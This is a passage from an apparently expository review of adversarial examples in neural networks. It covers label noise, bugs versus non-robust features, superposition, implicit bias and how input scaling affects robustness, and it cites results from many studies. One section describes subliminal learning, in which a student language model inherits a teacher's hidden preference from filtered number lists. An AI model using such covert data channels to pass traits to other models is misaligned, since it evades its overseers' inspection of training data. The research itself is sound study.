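The network became vulnerable late in training. After one pass through the training pictures, it was still robust, presumably because it had learned the simple rule. To reduce its training error further, it had to fit the wrong labels. Among roughly 5,000 white pictures, about 500 are labelled black, and only the noise distinguishes them from the rest. To separate them, the network must react strongly to tiny differences, which also makes it easy to attack. Nakkiran found that this vulnerability appears only when the data has both pixel noise and wrong labels.

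The noise in one picture doesn't help predict the label of the next, so the attack exploits nothing that predicts labels. Nakkiran makes this claim for any reasonable definition of a feature that depends only on the data's geometry, and he rejects the definition Ilyas and colleagues use. Engstrom and colleagues point out that standard networks stay robust on the same squares if there is no label noise or overfitting. The weakness comes from both the errors in the training set and a training procedure that fits them.

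Real datasets contain such errors too. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, found wrong labels in CIFAR and MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. They identify label noise as one cause of adversarial vulnerability, and report that adversarially trained networks do not fit some of the wrong labels. But removing the wrong labels was not enough to make networks robust. According to *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022), human labellers' mistakes do less harm than random errors at the same rate. So the mechanism probably operates in ordinary datasets, but the squares exaggerate it.

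### What the original authors conceded

Ilyas and colleagues had little to retract, since they had never claimed that all adversarial examples are features. In a footnote to their paper, they had already accepted that Nakkiran's examples do not exploit non-robust features and that vulnerability may have other causes. In their reply to Nakkiran, they noted that earlier theoretical work had traced some adversarial examples to overfitting and high dimension.

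In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues contrast the view that adversarial examples come from bugs, which better training might remove, with the view that they come from features that help predict the label. They argue that bugs alone are not a sufficient explanation, so fixing them would still leave adversarial examples. Nakkiran thinks adversarial examples come from both: standard attacks find features, "but bugs are abundant as well".

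On this reading, little is left to dispute in principle. The open question is how many examples of each kind ordinary attacks produce.

### Measuring the mixture

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* proposes a way to measure this. For each network they attack, the researchers train four more with the same design and procedure but different random starting parameters. They average the four networks' outputs, which are probabilities for the ten classes, and compare the average for the original picture with the average for the altered one:

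score = JS(original, altered) / ρ

JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The divisor ρ is the average distance between two unaltered pictures, one from the original class and one from the class that the attack produced. A score of 1 means that, for the four networks, the two versions of the picture differ as much as an ordinary dog and an ordinary frog do on average. A score near 0 means that the two versions barely differ for the networks, and the researchers call such an example an adversarial bug.

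This assumes that networks trained from different starting points learn much the same predictive features. If so, a change to a real feature should affect all of them.

The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 for projected gradient descent with 100 steps. A successful attack counts as a bug if its score is below 0.05.

| Limit (max norm) | Accuracy under attack | Bugs among successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
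| 1/255 | 66.5% | 51.4% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 32.3% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 10.4% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.1% |

The first figure depends heavily on the threshold. At 1/255, the share of bugs is 23.1% with a threshold of 0.01 and 64.3% with a threshold of 0.10. At 8/255, it is at most 0.2% with any of the three thresholds. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, the share also falls steeply, from 22.3% at 3/255 to 0.6% at 8/255.

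Bugs do not disappear as the limit grows. Every change allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 8/255, and Nakkiran found non-transferring changes for nearly all pictures at the larger limit. The number of bugs rises at first: the table implies roughly 14 per 100 test pictures at 1/255 and 29 at 3/255, given that the network classifies 94.1% of unaltered pictures correctly. The share of adversarial examples that are bugs still falls, because a standard attack keeps lowering the loss as far as the limit allows, and at larger limits it changes the features that all the networks use. An example that combines a bug with such a change gets a high score, even if the bug alone would have been enough to fool the network. The researchers expect a continuous spectrum between the two kinds.

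Adversarial training affects both how often attacks succeed and what share of the successful ones are bugs. An adversarially trained network still had 78.8% accuracy at a perturbation size of 5/255, where the standard network had almost none. Of the attacks that succeeded at that size, 29.8% were bugs, and this share fell to 2.3% only at 32/255.

### Two further signs of a difference

The researchers also tested whether the two kinds of example survive small transformations. During training they had randomly flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured the pictures, which encourages a network to use features that these transformations leave intact. They made adversarial examples with a limit of 16/255 and transformed them in the same ways.

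Standard adversarial examples kept their target label 95.1% of the time, while those built with Nakkiran's method kept it only 3.9% of the time and returned to the correct label 85.7% of the time. This is consistent with the idea that Nakkiran's examples exploit accidents of one network's parameters. The result is not conclusive, because his attack balances two opposing aims, and an image that barely satisfies both might lose its target label easily even if it contains a pattern from the data.

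The second sign comes from *sharpness-aware minimisation* (SAM), a training method that looks for parameters at which the loss stays low even if the parameters shift slightly. It resembles adversarial training, but applies the worst-case change to the network's parameters instead of the picture. Earlier researchers noticed that SAM makes networks somewhat more robust, and suggested that this is because the networks learn more robust features.

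*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* argues that SAM removes bugs instead. At 1/255, only 9.2% of successful attacks on a SAM-trained network were bugs, compared with 51.4% for standard training, and accuracy under attack rose from 66.5% to 79.1%. The change needed to mislead the network by altering the shared features averaged 0.013 in the max norm for both standard training and SAM, and 0.051 for adversarial training. At 3/255, which is close to 0.013, SAM raised accuracy only from 3.7% to 7.5%, because an attacker who can alter the features enough to mislead the network no longer needs the bugs.

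SAM may also have affected the measurement. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) found in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* that SAM makes separately trained networks more alike, so attacks on one network would disturb the others more and fewer examples would count as bugs. The gain in accuracy at 1/255 suggests that this is not the whole effect.

### Does failure to transfer rule out a pattern in the data?

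The metric counts an example that affects only one network as exploiting no feature of the data. A simple experiment in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) shows that such an example can still exploit one. The researchers trained a linear classifier and a quadratic one, which could also use products of pixel values, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Attacks transferred between them more than 60% of the time.

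The researchers then altered two pixels in the centre of every picture. The two pixels had opposite signs in the 3s and the same sign in the 7s, so their product predicted the label perfectly, but only the quadratic classifier could use it. Attacks on the quadratic classifier reversed the sign of this product. These attacks did not transfer to the linear classifier at all, even though they exploited the best feature in the dataset.

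Nakkiran and the 2026 paper compare networks of the same design, which makes such a mismatch less likely. The 2026 paper bases its assumption partly on Somepalli and colleagues, who compared networks at points on planes through three training pictures. Two ResNet-18s with different starting parameters gave the same label at 83.7% of the points. But these points are mostly blends of ordinary pictures, and networks that give the same labels there may give different labels when an attack changes a picture in other directions.

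There are also reasons to expect networks trained on the same data to differ. A car can be recognised by its headlights, wheels or windows, and Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, argue that each network tends to learn only some of the features that would be sufficient, depending on its random starting parameters. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, averaging the outputs of ten networks that differed only in their starting parameters raised accuracy from 71.7% to 76.9%, so the networks had not all learned the same things.

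*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) presents evidence that networks share robust features more widely than non-robust ones. *DVERGE* (2020) trained groups of networks to learn different non-robust features, and only 3–6% of the attacks that succeeded on one member also fooled another.

Using several comparison networks helps, but mainly with common features. If half of all networks learn a certain feature, the chance that all four comparison networks lack it is about 6%. If only one network in twenty learns it, the chance is 81%. An attack on a rare feature would usually count as a bug, even if the feature predicts labels well.

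Retraining is a better test, because a new network can learn a feature it might otherwise have missed. In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) altered pictures so that a single change made two networks predict different wrong classes, both chosen at random. This worked for over 90% of CIFAR-10 pictures, even when the networks had the same design and starting parameters. For such a pair, new ResNet-18s trained on the altered pictures scored 50.1% on ordinary test pictures when they learned from the first network's wrong labels, and 59.2% when they learned from the second's. Robust features may have leaked in, as they can with any random targets, but the pictures clearly contained useful patterns for both classes, and each original network had responded to only one set.

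Nakkiran's examples failed this test, and failed it again in the 2026 replication. These results are much stronger evidence of bugs than the examples' failure to transfer. But whether examples fail the test depends partly on which network is trained. After training on one of Waseda and colleagues' datasets, a ResNet-18 scored 10.2%, no better than guessing, while VGG-16, a network with a different design, scored 71.0% after training on the same data.

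The 2026 paper classified examples from ordinary attacks by their effect on four other networks, so the 51.4% it classed as bugs at 1/255 may include some that exploit predictive but uncommon features. It did not retrain a network on only the examples it classed as bugs.

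## How far do these features depend on the network and its training?

The difference between VGG-16 and ResNet-18 suggests that a network's design affects which useful patterns it picks up. The training method may matter too.

Li and colleagues compared supervised learning with three *self-supervised* methods, in which a network learns from pictures without labels:

- *Contrastive learning* alters each picture in two ways, for example by cropping and recolouring it, and trains the network to give both versions similar outputs.
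- *Masked-image modelling* hides parts of each picture and trains the network to fill them in.
- *Diffusion models* learn to remove random noise from pictures.

### Do other training methods find the same features?

Li and colleagues made two new versions of each training set with the procedure Ilyas and colleagues had used to make their robustified pictures. An adversarially trained network supplied the robust features, and a network with standard training supplied the non-robust ones.

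They then trained networks on each version with all four methods. Because self-supervised networks do not output labels, the researchers froze each one and trained a linear classifier on its outputs, using the labels from the same version of the training set.

Some methods do worse than others even on ordinary pictures, so the comparison uses a ratio:

relative usefulness = accuracy after training on one kind of feature / accuracy after training on the original pictures

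A score of 1 means that the method does as well with these features alone as with the original pictures. The overall score is the lowest of the four methods' scores:

| Dataset | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.791 | 0.307 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 0.672 | 0.134 |

Li and colleagues report that non-robust features on Tiny-ImageNet scored 0.645 with supervised learning and 0.074 with contrastive learning, so the true minimum score should be no higher than 0.074. From these scores, they conclude that non-robust features are not "real features".

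The scores show that the training method matters, but there are several problems with concluding from this that the features are not real. First, the features are of some use to the other methods. The contrastive network scored 0.433 on CIFAR-10. If its accuracy on unaltered pictures was 78.5%, as in a related test, its accuracy with non-robust features would be about 34%, more than three times that of guessing.

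Second, the two kinds of feature differed in size as well as robustness. The procedure could change a picture by any amount to add robust features, but by at most 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm to add non-robust ones. A supervised network can reduce its training loss by using any pattern that predicts the label, however faint. Such small changes barely help a network fill in missing patches, so it may not learn them even if they predict the label very well.

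Third, the non-robust features came from a supervised network in the first place, so it is not surprising that they suit supervised learning best. This can't be the whole explanation, because the robust features also came from a supervised network and worked well with all four methods. But Li and colleagues also extracted non-robust features from self-supervised networks, this time starting from random noise instead of pictures. The table shows the accuracy of new networks trained on these features from CIFAR-10:

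| Source of the features | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked-image | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive network | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Masked-image network | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Diffusion network | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

Each method does best with the features from its own kind of network, so supervised learning is not unusual in having its own features. The first row is also hard to explain by faintness alone, because a supervised network will use any pattern that predicts its training labels, yet it learned little from the contrastive features that helped with ordinary pictures.

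Similarly, adversarial examples for one supervised network transferred well to supervised networks of other designs, but poorly to networks trained by other methods, even those of the same design. This divide between training methods is not absolute. An attack on the contrastive training loss lowered classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, but a simplified version, which only pushed the network's output away from its output for the original picture, lowered it to 33.2%.

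Li and colleagues compare non-robust features to a *backdoor*, a meaningless mark that someone plants in training pictures so that a network will associate it with a label. The comparison fails in one important respect, because non-robust features, unlike a planted mark, help a supervised network classify ordinary pictures it has never seen. Under the original definition, a feature can be useful even if some methods cannot learn it.

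### Fragile pieces of visible patterns

A non-robust feature might also be a small piece of something that people recognise. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* distinguishes fragile features that respond to such pieces, like the texture of a dog's nose, from those that respond to unrelated quirks of the dataset. The paper calls the first kind *entangled* with robust features.

The researchers looked for entangled features by training networks on relabelled adversarial examples, so that the networks would learn mainly non-robust features. They tested these networks on robustified test pictures, in which only robust features should predict the label. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the networks should have done no better than guessing.

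With random targets, the networks scored 21% to 23% on the robustified CIFAR-10 pictures, where guessing scores 10%. To rule out leaked robust features, the researchers also used fixed targets, and the scores fell to 11% to 14%. On ImageNet-9, a set of photographs in nine classes, the scores were 22% to 24%, about twice the score for guessing.

The evidence for entanglement is therefore modest on CIFAR-10 and clearer on ImageNet-9. It also depends on the robustifying procedure having left no independent fragile patterns in the test images, because the networks could have used any that remained instead.

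Entanglement would help explain why networks share robust features more widely than non-robust ones, since each network may pick up different pieces of the same visible pattern. The paper tested a standard network on pictures rebuilt from other networks' features. The tested network scored 58.3% when the features came from another standard network, but 79.9% when they came from one with very mild adversarial training (a limit of 1/16 in the ℓ2 norm). Attacks aimed at a particular wrong label also transferred much better when the researchers computed them on a mildly robust network. On this account, the pieces are all in the data, but a network's design and random starting point influence which ones it uses.

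### Superposition

Another group of explanations concerns how a network stores the features it has learned. Researchers often describe the activity of a layer, h, as a sum of directions, one for each feature:

h = Σ aᵢ vᵢ

Here aᵢ is the strength of feature i in the current picture, and vᵢ is its direction, with length 1. To find out how strongly feature j is present, the next layer can take the inner product of h with vⱼ:

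⟨vⱼ, h⟩ = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩, summed over all i other than j

If all the directions are at right angles, the second term is zero. But a layer with 20 dimensions has room for only 20 such directions. If a network stores 100 features there, their directions must overlap, which is called superposition, and each feature then affects the readings of others. This interference is usually small because most features are absent from any one picture.

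Suppose, for example, that one of the 100 features is "whiskers", and that its direction has an inner product of 0.2 or −0.2 with the direction of every other feature. If a picture has no whiskers but shows three other features at full strength (1), they change the whiskers reading by at most 0.6. The network can learn to ignore readings that low. Now suppose an attacker takes a blank picture and changes every feature by 0.05, up or down, whichever raises the whiskers reading. The whiskers feature contributes 0.05, and the other 99 contribute 99 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.99. The total is 1.04, so the network responds as if whiskers were fully present.

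#### Evidence from toy networks

Nelson Elhage and colleagues proposed this link to adversarial examples in 2022, and Gorton and Lewis tested it on a toy network. The network compresses a list of 100 numbers, one for each feature, into 20 values and then approximately reconstructs the list from them. There are no labels, and an attack is more successful the more it worsens the reconstruction.

Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition by varying how often features appeared in the data. Rare features seldom interfere with each other, so the network can store more of them. They trained 30 networks on data in which features ranged from always present to present 10% of the time. Networks that stored more features per dimension were generally more vulnerable, although vulnerability dipped when the network arranged its features in opposite pairs. In a second experiment, adversarial training reduced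 the number of features per dimension. The standard network they examined had about twice as much interference as its robust counterpart.

Both experiments are interventions, so they provide causal evidence about toy networks. The first is less direct, because making features rarer changes both the superposition and the inputs used to measure robustness. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in inputs should have made the networks look more robust, which would work against their result.

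For ResNet18, trained on ImageNet, the evidence is weaker because nobody can set or directly measure the amount of superposition in such a network. As a proxy, Gorton and Lewis used a *sparse autoencoder*, which reconstructs a layer's activity from a few directions and should do so less accurately when more features overlap. It reconstructed the activity of adversarially trained networks more accurately than that of standard ones, which suggests that adversarially trained networks have less superposition. But its errors might also shrink if adversarial training only made the activity vary along fewer directions.

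They also counted the autoencoder's active features. In the last stage of the network, the average was 126 for ordinary pictures and 351 for pictures altered by projected gradient descent, as one would expect if attacks work by activating many interfering features. The one-step attack raised the average only to 128. So there is evidence that adversarial training affects a proxy for superposition in a real network, but no experiment in such a network that changes superposition and measures the effect on robustness.

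#### Evidence from classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues introduced labels with an artificial classification task. Each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence. They can therefore recalculate the correct label after every attack, without relying on human judgement or a limit on the attack's size to decide whether the input still belongs to its original class.

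Their network compresses the evidence for k classes into m dimensions before choosing a label. When m was smaller than k, the class directions had to overlap, and attacks succeeded. When m equalled k, the network learned class directions at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded, because any change large enough to alter the network's answer also altered the correct answer.

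The researchers could also predict what the attacks would look like. To turn class j into class k, the best change is

δ ∝ Wₑᵀ (wₖ − wⱼ)

where Wₑ is the matrix that compresses the input and wⱼ and wₖ are the directions for the two classes. The attack therefore alters evidence for unrelated classes as well, in proportion to how far their directions overlap with the difference between the two. The changes found by projected gradient descent matched this formula closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match.

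The data influenced how the directions were arranged. When the input numbers were independent, networks with different starting parameters arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. When classes tended to occur together in a fixed circular order, the networks settled on nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred. So correlations in the data can determine which attacks work, even when the immediate cause of an attack's success is how the network stores features.

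For real pictures, Stevinson and colleagues trained *vision transformers*, another common network design, and narrowed the layer before the output. They checked whether the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would affect the scores of classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrowed layer had 2 dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had 10.

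The narrowing is a real intervention, but this correlation measures the form of the attacks, not how easily they succeed. With 10 dimensions, overlap between the classes in this layer explains little of that form. The correlation can also be high in a wider layer if training compresses the activity into few dimensions. When the researchers strengthened *weight decay*, a standard penalty on large parameters, the effective number of dimensions fell from 29 to 6 and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

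#### Superposition and non-robust features

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* connects superposition with the older account based on features in the data. The researcher used the toy network of Gorton and Lewis, but chose in advance which features were robust, multiplying 30 of the 100 features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2, and counting the weak ones as non-robust. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly those 70 features at all four levels of rarity tested. Standard training kept all 100 at the two levels where features were rarest. The researcher concludes that adversarial training reduces superposition by discarding non-robust features, which leaves fewer to store.

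The experiment shows this for the toy network, but the design makes the result rather likely. When features are rarest, about three strong features are present at a time, each with a value near 5.7. An attack can change the input by up to a tenth of its average size, or about 1. That is roughly five times the largest possible value of a weak feature, so the network loses little by ignoring the weak features. The data also has no labels, so "non-robust" here means only "weak", and the result does not directly concern patterns that predict a class.

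#### Objections to the superposition account

Elhage and colleagues had shown only that vulnerability and superposition rise together. One objection from critics was that a network that has to learn more features also gives an attacker more features to exploit, so the features themselves, rather than superposition, might cause the vulnerability. Stevinson and colleagues largely answered this objection for simple networks by using an artificial task, where they could remove the overlap by adding dimensions while keeping the classes the same, but the objection still stands for real image classifiers.

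Critics also questioned the measure of features per dimension, which depends on the size of the network's weights. In many networks, one can enlarge the weights, and so raise the measure, without changing any classification. The toy networks avoid this problem because they use the same weights to compress and to reconstruct, so enlarging them would spoil the reconstruction. But the measure cannot be applied directly to ordinary classifiers, which is one reason Gorton and Lewis needed a proxy.

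A third objection is that if narrow layers force features to overlap, deep and narrow networks should be less robust than shallow and wide ones of the same size, yet Huang and colleagues found the opposite in 2022. Defenders can fairly reply that a narrow layer may store fewer features, so it need not have more superposition. But this reply makes the account harder to test, since nobody can count the features in a real network.

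### Training can choose a fragile solution

Even if a network can represent a robust solution, training may not find it. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved this for a class of networks with one hidden layer of *ReLU* units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged.

The training examples in their theorem are vectors of d numbers, each with Euclidean norm √d, and no two are very similar. A robust network for such data is easy to construct with one hidden unit per example, which responds only to that example. To reverse an answer, an attacker then needs a change of order √d, about as large as the distance between examples.

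The researchers studied *gradient flow*, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Earlier work had shown that once gradient flow labels every training example correctly, it heads towards a network that satisfies the standard optimality conditions for this problem:

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ N(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example

The margin on example xᵢ is yᵢN(xᵢ), where N(xᵢ) is the network's output and yᵢ is the label, +1 or −1. Among networks that fit the data with a given margin, training favours those with small parameters. This preference is called an *implicit bias* because the training loss doesn't include it. A linear classifier with small parameters and a fixed margin is also robust. Vardi and colleagues proved that a network with a hidden layer can have small parameters at a fixed margin and still not be robust.

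In their setting, one direction is enough to reverse the network's answer on every training example:

z ∝ Σ yᵢ xᵢ

The attacker subtracts z from positive examples and adds it to negative ones. Like the perturbation Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki derived for attacks on similar networks, z is a faint composite of the training set. If the examples are almost at right angles to each other and about as numerous as the dimensions d, the size of z stays roughly constant as d grows, while the robust network tolerates changes of order √d. Making the network wider does not help. Since z depends only on the training data, it works against every network that gradient flow could reach, which would explain why attacks transfer between networks in this setting.

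The theorem covers only training examples, and its main form requires fewer examples than dimensions. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, removed both limits by studying data that form k well-separated clusters, each with a single label. They proved that gradient flow reaches networks that classify new examples accurately but are still fragile. If both labels have a fair share of the clusters, a change of order √(d/k) to the input is enough to alter the prediction, where d is the number of dimensions. With a hundred times as many clusters, the change can be ten times smaller, while a robust network could still tolerate changes of order √d.

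The two networks differ in how many directions they are sensitive to. Near any example, the robust network responds only to changes in the direction of that example's cluster, while the trained network responds to the directions of all k clusters, so an attacker can combine small changes in each. Frei and colleagues contrast the trained network with a *nearest-neighbour* classifier, which gives each new example the label of the most similar training example. When the clusters are tight, this classifier is just as accurate, but an attacker needs a change of order √d to fool it.

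On such data, the network doesn't have to be fragile, since a robust classifier would work just as well. But the fragility is still related to the data. The attack moves an example along the sum of the cluster centres, each multiplied by its cluster's label, and Frei and colleagues also prove that an example's inner product with this sum almost always has the same sign as the example's label. This inner product is therefore a useful feature of the data, although the network's reliance on it comes from training. The feature is non-robust if the perturbation set allows changes somewhat larger than √(d/k).

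The network's design also matters. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, replaced ReLU with a polynomial version of it and proved that gradient flow then reaches a network that is both accurate and robust on this kind of clustered data. The same data can therefore lead to a fragile or a robust network, depending on the activation function. These theorems concern networks with one hidden layer and very tidy data, so they do not establish how much of the fragility of a large image classifier comes from implicit bias.

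### Signals for a particular learner

A more extreme case comes from language models, where a dataset can carry a signal that some models pick up much more readily than others. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*. They instructed one model, the teacher, to love a certain animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They removed anything that was not a number, then trained a second model, the student, on the lists. The student became more likely to name that animal as its favourite.

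The effect seemed to require a shared origin. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises the finding that the student can inherit the trait from unrelated data as long as both models come from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason for this. Under certain conditions, training the student on the teacher's outputs moves it in the teacher's direction if both start from the same parameters. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the student can trace the numbers back to the teacher's preference only if it shares the internal structures that turned that preference into slightly different numbers.

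Newer evidence weakens the requirement. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what the teacher and the student had in common. For students trained on number lists, the table shows how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control student, and the typical rise in the probability of naming the animal among those students. Pythia and OLMo are families of small language models, and all rows but the last compare Pythia models.

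| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Every kind of pair showed more transfer than chance would produce, so a shared origin is not necessary, but it made transfer much stronger. This advantage was inconsistent when students learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each next word instead of from number lists.

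Part of the signal is also quite simple. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only their overall frequencies. In same-model pairs of Pythia models, 40% to 92% of the effect survived, though only 5% to 36% did in OLMo models. Anyone could detect the difference in frequencies by counting, but they couldn't tell from the counts that the frequencies are linked to a love of cats, because that link is in the models.

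The effect can also depend on details of training. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied students trained with LoRA, a method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and learns a small correction to them. The effect was strongest for corrections of intermediate complexity and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the prompt. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same opening instructions as the training and in 12.9% when it used none, compared with 8.9% for the base model. However, Tang and colleagues found transfer in a much smaller model when they trained all the parameters, so LoRA is probably not essential.

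Subliminal learning resembles the experiments with relabelled pictures, since in both a model learns something from another model's outputs that people do not see there. But a preference for cats is neither correct nor incorrect, so the only sign that the student has learned it is that it now resembles the teacher. A network trained on relabelled pictures can also classify new photographs correctly, even when its design differs from the first network's. A signal that only related models can pick up would not explain that.

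## Does the data or the chosen distance make a feature non-robust?

A classifier's design and training affect which useful features it learns. Whether such a feature counts as robust also depends on how one measures the size of a change to the input. A small example without a neural network shows how much the choice of measure matters.

### A change of units

Suppose objects belong to two equally common classes, +1 and −1, and a program can take two measurements of each object. Both measurements are normally distributed within each class. Measurement A averages 1 in class +1 and −1 in class −1, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. Measurement B averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The program classifies an object by the sign of whichever measurement it uses.

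B is the better predictor, because its averages lie two standard deviations from zero and A's lie only one. But if an attacker can shift a measurement by 0.2 in the wrong direction, a typical B value goes from 0.1 to −0.1, while A remains almost as predictive.

If we now record B in units one twentieth the size, like switching from metres to units of five centimetres, its averages become 2 and −2 and its standard deviation becomes 1. The attacker can still shift the recorded number by 0.2.

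| Measurement | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, shift of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 84.1% | 78.8% |
| B, original units | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| B, smaller units | 97.7% | 96.4% |

Converting B to smaller units doesn't change the information it carries about the label, and its correlation with the label stays at 0.89. But its worst-case correlation rises from −0.89 to 0.80, so the conversion turns a useful, non-robust feature into a robust one.

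The definition that Ilyas and colleagues use might seem to prevent this, because it scales every feature to have variance 1. But the scaling applies to the feature's output, while the attacker changes the raw input. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, derived a formula that separates the two for linear features, which are weighted sums of the input numbers with weights a:

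worst-case correlation = E[ y · f(x) ] − ε · ‖a‖\* / ‖a‖_Σ

The first term is the feature's correlation with the label, which depends only on the feature and the data. In the second term, ‖a‖\* is the most a change of size 1 can move the weighted sum, so it depends on the attacker's norm. The divisor ‖a‖_Σ is the standard deviation of the weighted sum across the data. A linear feature is therefore fragile if an attacker can move it far relative to how much it varies across the data, and this ratio depends on both the dataset and the norm.

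### The same effect in pictures

The brightness scale of a picture is partly a convention, and changing it has a similar effect to rescaling one measurement and leaving the others alone. This answers the objection that pixels can't be rescaled separately because they all share the same unit.

Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, made versions of CIFAR-10 with higher *saturation*. Increasing saturation moves each pixel value away from mid-grey towards 0 or 1. At saturation level 16, a value of 0.6 becomes about 0.91 and 0.4 becomes about 0.09. The change is in principle exactly reversible, and the objects in the pictures are still recognisable.

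They trained new networks on each version and tested them on pictures from the same version. Networks with standard training kept nearly all of their original accuracy up to level 16. For adversarially trained networks, accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 85.4% to 80.0%, but accuracy under attack rose from 43.2% to 79.7%. The attack limit was 8/255 in the max norm throughout. Gamma correction, a common way to adjust a picture's exposure, also changed accuracy under attack considerably.

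The same limit allows different changes on a different scale. A step of 8/255 on the saturated scale can lower a bright pixel from 0.9 to about 0.73 on the original scale, but one just above mid-grey only from 0.51 to about 0.504. The attacker can therefore change very bright and very dark pixels more than before, but can barely change those near mid-grey.

Ding and colleagues also give a mathematical reason. An invertible transformation of the data doesn't affect the accuracy of the best possible classifier, which can undo the transformation first, but it can change that classifier's accuracy under attack. In their example, points fill a cube evenly and the label depends on whether the first coordinate exceeds 1/2. Attacks with limit ε succeed on a share 2ε of the points. After an invertible rearrangement of the points, the label depends on whether the sum of all d coordinates exceeds d/2,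 and attacks succeed on a share of at least 1 − 1/(4dε²). For 3,072 coordinates and a limit of 8/255, the share rises from about 6% to at least 92%.

Ding and colleagues conclude that the data distribution alone can affect robustness. But for the best possible classifier, transforming the pictures and keeping the norm is equivalent to keeping the pictures and transforming the norm, so one can also describe their result as a change of distance. The equivalence is not exact for trained networks, because the scale of the inputs also affects training.

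The experiments did not trace the effect to a simple property of the data. The average distance between classes, for example, did not explain it. Among versions of the handwritten digits with the same average distance between classes, 89.6% to 91.3% of predictions survived attack for blurred digits, compared with about 98.5% for scaled black-and-white ones.

### Two distances in one model

Ilyas and colleagues studied the relation between data and distance in a model with two normally distributed classes. Their averages are μ\* and −μ\*, and both have the same *covariance* Σ\*, a matrix that records how much the data vary in every direction. Training looks for the average and covariance that make the training data most probable. The resulting classifier gives a new input x the label

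sign( xᵀ Σ\*⁻¹ μ\* )

The covariance also defines a distance. It measures a change δ as

√( δᵀ Σ\*⁻¹ δ )

which counts a change as large if it is large compared with the data's usual variation in that direction. If A and B are the two coordinates, shifting A by 0.2 has a length of 0.2 in this distance, while shifting B by 0.2 has a length of 4. The attacker's ℓ2 norm gives both shifts a length of 0.2.

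The first theorem says how much this mismatch costs. The attacker can make any change but pays for its size at a rate C. The attack then raises the classifier's loss by

tr[ ( I + (C·Σ\* − I)⁻¹ )² ] − d

where I is the identity matrix, d is the number of dimensions and tr adds up the diagonal entries. A direction in which the data have variance s contributes (Cs/(Cs − 1))² − 1, which is large if s is small. With C = 10, two directions with variance 1 contribute 0.47 in total. If the variances are 1.8 and 0.2, which have the same sum, the total is 3.12. For a given total variance, the damage is smallest when the data vary equally in all directions, so that the two distances agree up to a constant factor.

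This supports the view that vulnerability reflects a mismatch between two distances, but it doesn't account for whether a feature is useful. The formula contains the covariance but not the class averages, so a direction with little variation adds to the damage even if it doesn't help predict the label. The loss measures how improbable an input is for its class, and an attack can raise the loss without changing the classifier's prediction.

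The second theorem describes adversarial training. The classifier still learns the correct averages, but it learns a different covariance:

Σᵣ = ½ Σ\* + (1/λ) I + √( (1/λ) Σ\* + ¼ Σ\*² )

The number 1/λ grows with the attacker's limit. Adding a multiple of I makes the learned distance more like the ℓ2 norm, so training blends the two distances. The proof covers a slightly relaxed version of the training problem, which approaches the exact one very quickly as the number of dimensions increases.

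With 1/λ set to 0.1 for illustration, the learned variance of A rises only from 1 to 1.19, while that of B rises from 0.0025 to 0.117. The classifier now treats B as much noisier than it is. Standard training gives B 40 times the weight of A, and the blended covariance gives them nearly equal weights. The table shows the accuracy of both classifiers, with and without an attack of size 0.2 in the ℓ2 norm:

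| Covariance | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| True (standard training) | 98.7% | 9.0% |
| Blended (adversarial training) | 86.4% | 79.3% |

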